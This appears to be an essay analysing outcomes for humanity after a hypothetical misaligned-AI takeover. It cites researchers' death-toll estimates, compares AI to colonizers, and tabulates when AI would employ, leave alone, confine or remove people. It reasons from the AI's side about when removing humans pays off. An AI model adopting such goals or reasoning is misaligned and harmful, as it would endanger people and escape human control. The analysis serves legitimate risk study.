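Estimates of how many people would die if misaligned AI took over vary widely. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would almost certainly kill everyone. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has estimated a 40 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than half of all people and a 20 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent. He called an earlier, higher set of estimates extremely rough. All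 of these estimates are personal judgments about something that has never happened, and they assume a takeover occurs rather than estimating how likely one is.

### How AI differs from a colonizer

Unlike colonized peoples, who had no say in what the colonizers valued, people can decide how to train AI, test it before they rely on it, and refuse to build it. They also start out owning all the land, factories and weapons, as well as the AI itself. At present, humans benefit from AI's labor and decide which systems to keep.

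This is a large advantage, but people do not act as a single group. A company that automates its factories gets the profits, while its workers bear much of the loss. Governments may hesitate to restrain companies that supply their tax revenue and weapons, as imperial governments often hesitated to restrain settlers. Also, no one knows how to make sure that training gives AI the values its makers intend.

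AI might also need different places from colonists, who usually wanted fertile land with a mild climate, where many people already lived. Machines don't need soil and can work in deserts or in orbit, where solar panels get more light. Many Indigenous peoples kept land because it was too cold or dry for farmers, and people might likewise keep land that is inconvenient for AI. But the first robot factories would need existing roads, ports and power lines, most of which are near people. Land that seems useless can also become valuable later, as happened when bauxite was discovered on Aboriginal reserves.

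AI might expand much faster than any settler population. Colonies often took generations to gain enough settlers, but factories could build robots to fill that role, so the period when nobody wants the existing inhabitants' land might last only a few years.

### Employed, left alone, confined or removed

Even if human labor became worthless, AI would not necessarily remove people. Each of the four outcomes has its own conditions:

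| Outcome | What it would require | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | People's work is worth more than their upkeep and the other uses of their land and energy | Cheaper robots |
| Left alone | AI has little use for what people have, or respects their claim to it, or would lose too much by fighting, and does not see them as a threat | Growing demand for land or energy, or a human attempt to build a rival AI |
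| Confined | AI wants most of Earth's resources or fears what people might do, but cares about them slightly or finds killing them more costly than feeding them | A change in AI's goals, or cheaper ways to remove people |
| Removed | AI gains more from people's resources, or from ending a threat, than removal costs, and neither law nor concern for people holds it back | Nothing, if everyone is dead |

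The table covers AI that people do not control. If AI did what people wanted, people could live off its work without offering it anything. But the few who owned it might still face a similar choice about whether to keep or remove everyone else.

Employment looks like the least stable of the four outcomes, because it depends on robots remaining more expensive than people. Calculations by Davidson and Hadshar and by Binder both suggest that people would not stay cheaper for long once AI could run factories. People might be left alone for longer if AI moved most of its industry into space before it needed the rest of Earth. Confinement requires AI to have only slight concern for people, but people would then depend entirely on that concern and could not go on strike if it faded.

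These outcomes could also follow one another. People might work under AI's direction for several years, live for a while on what they had saved or still owned, and lose their land only when energy became scarce. Workers would have the most bargaining power in the first stage, while AI still needed them to build its factories. But wages might be high then, as they already are for electricians in Abilene, which would give many people a good reason to help build the machines that would later replace them.
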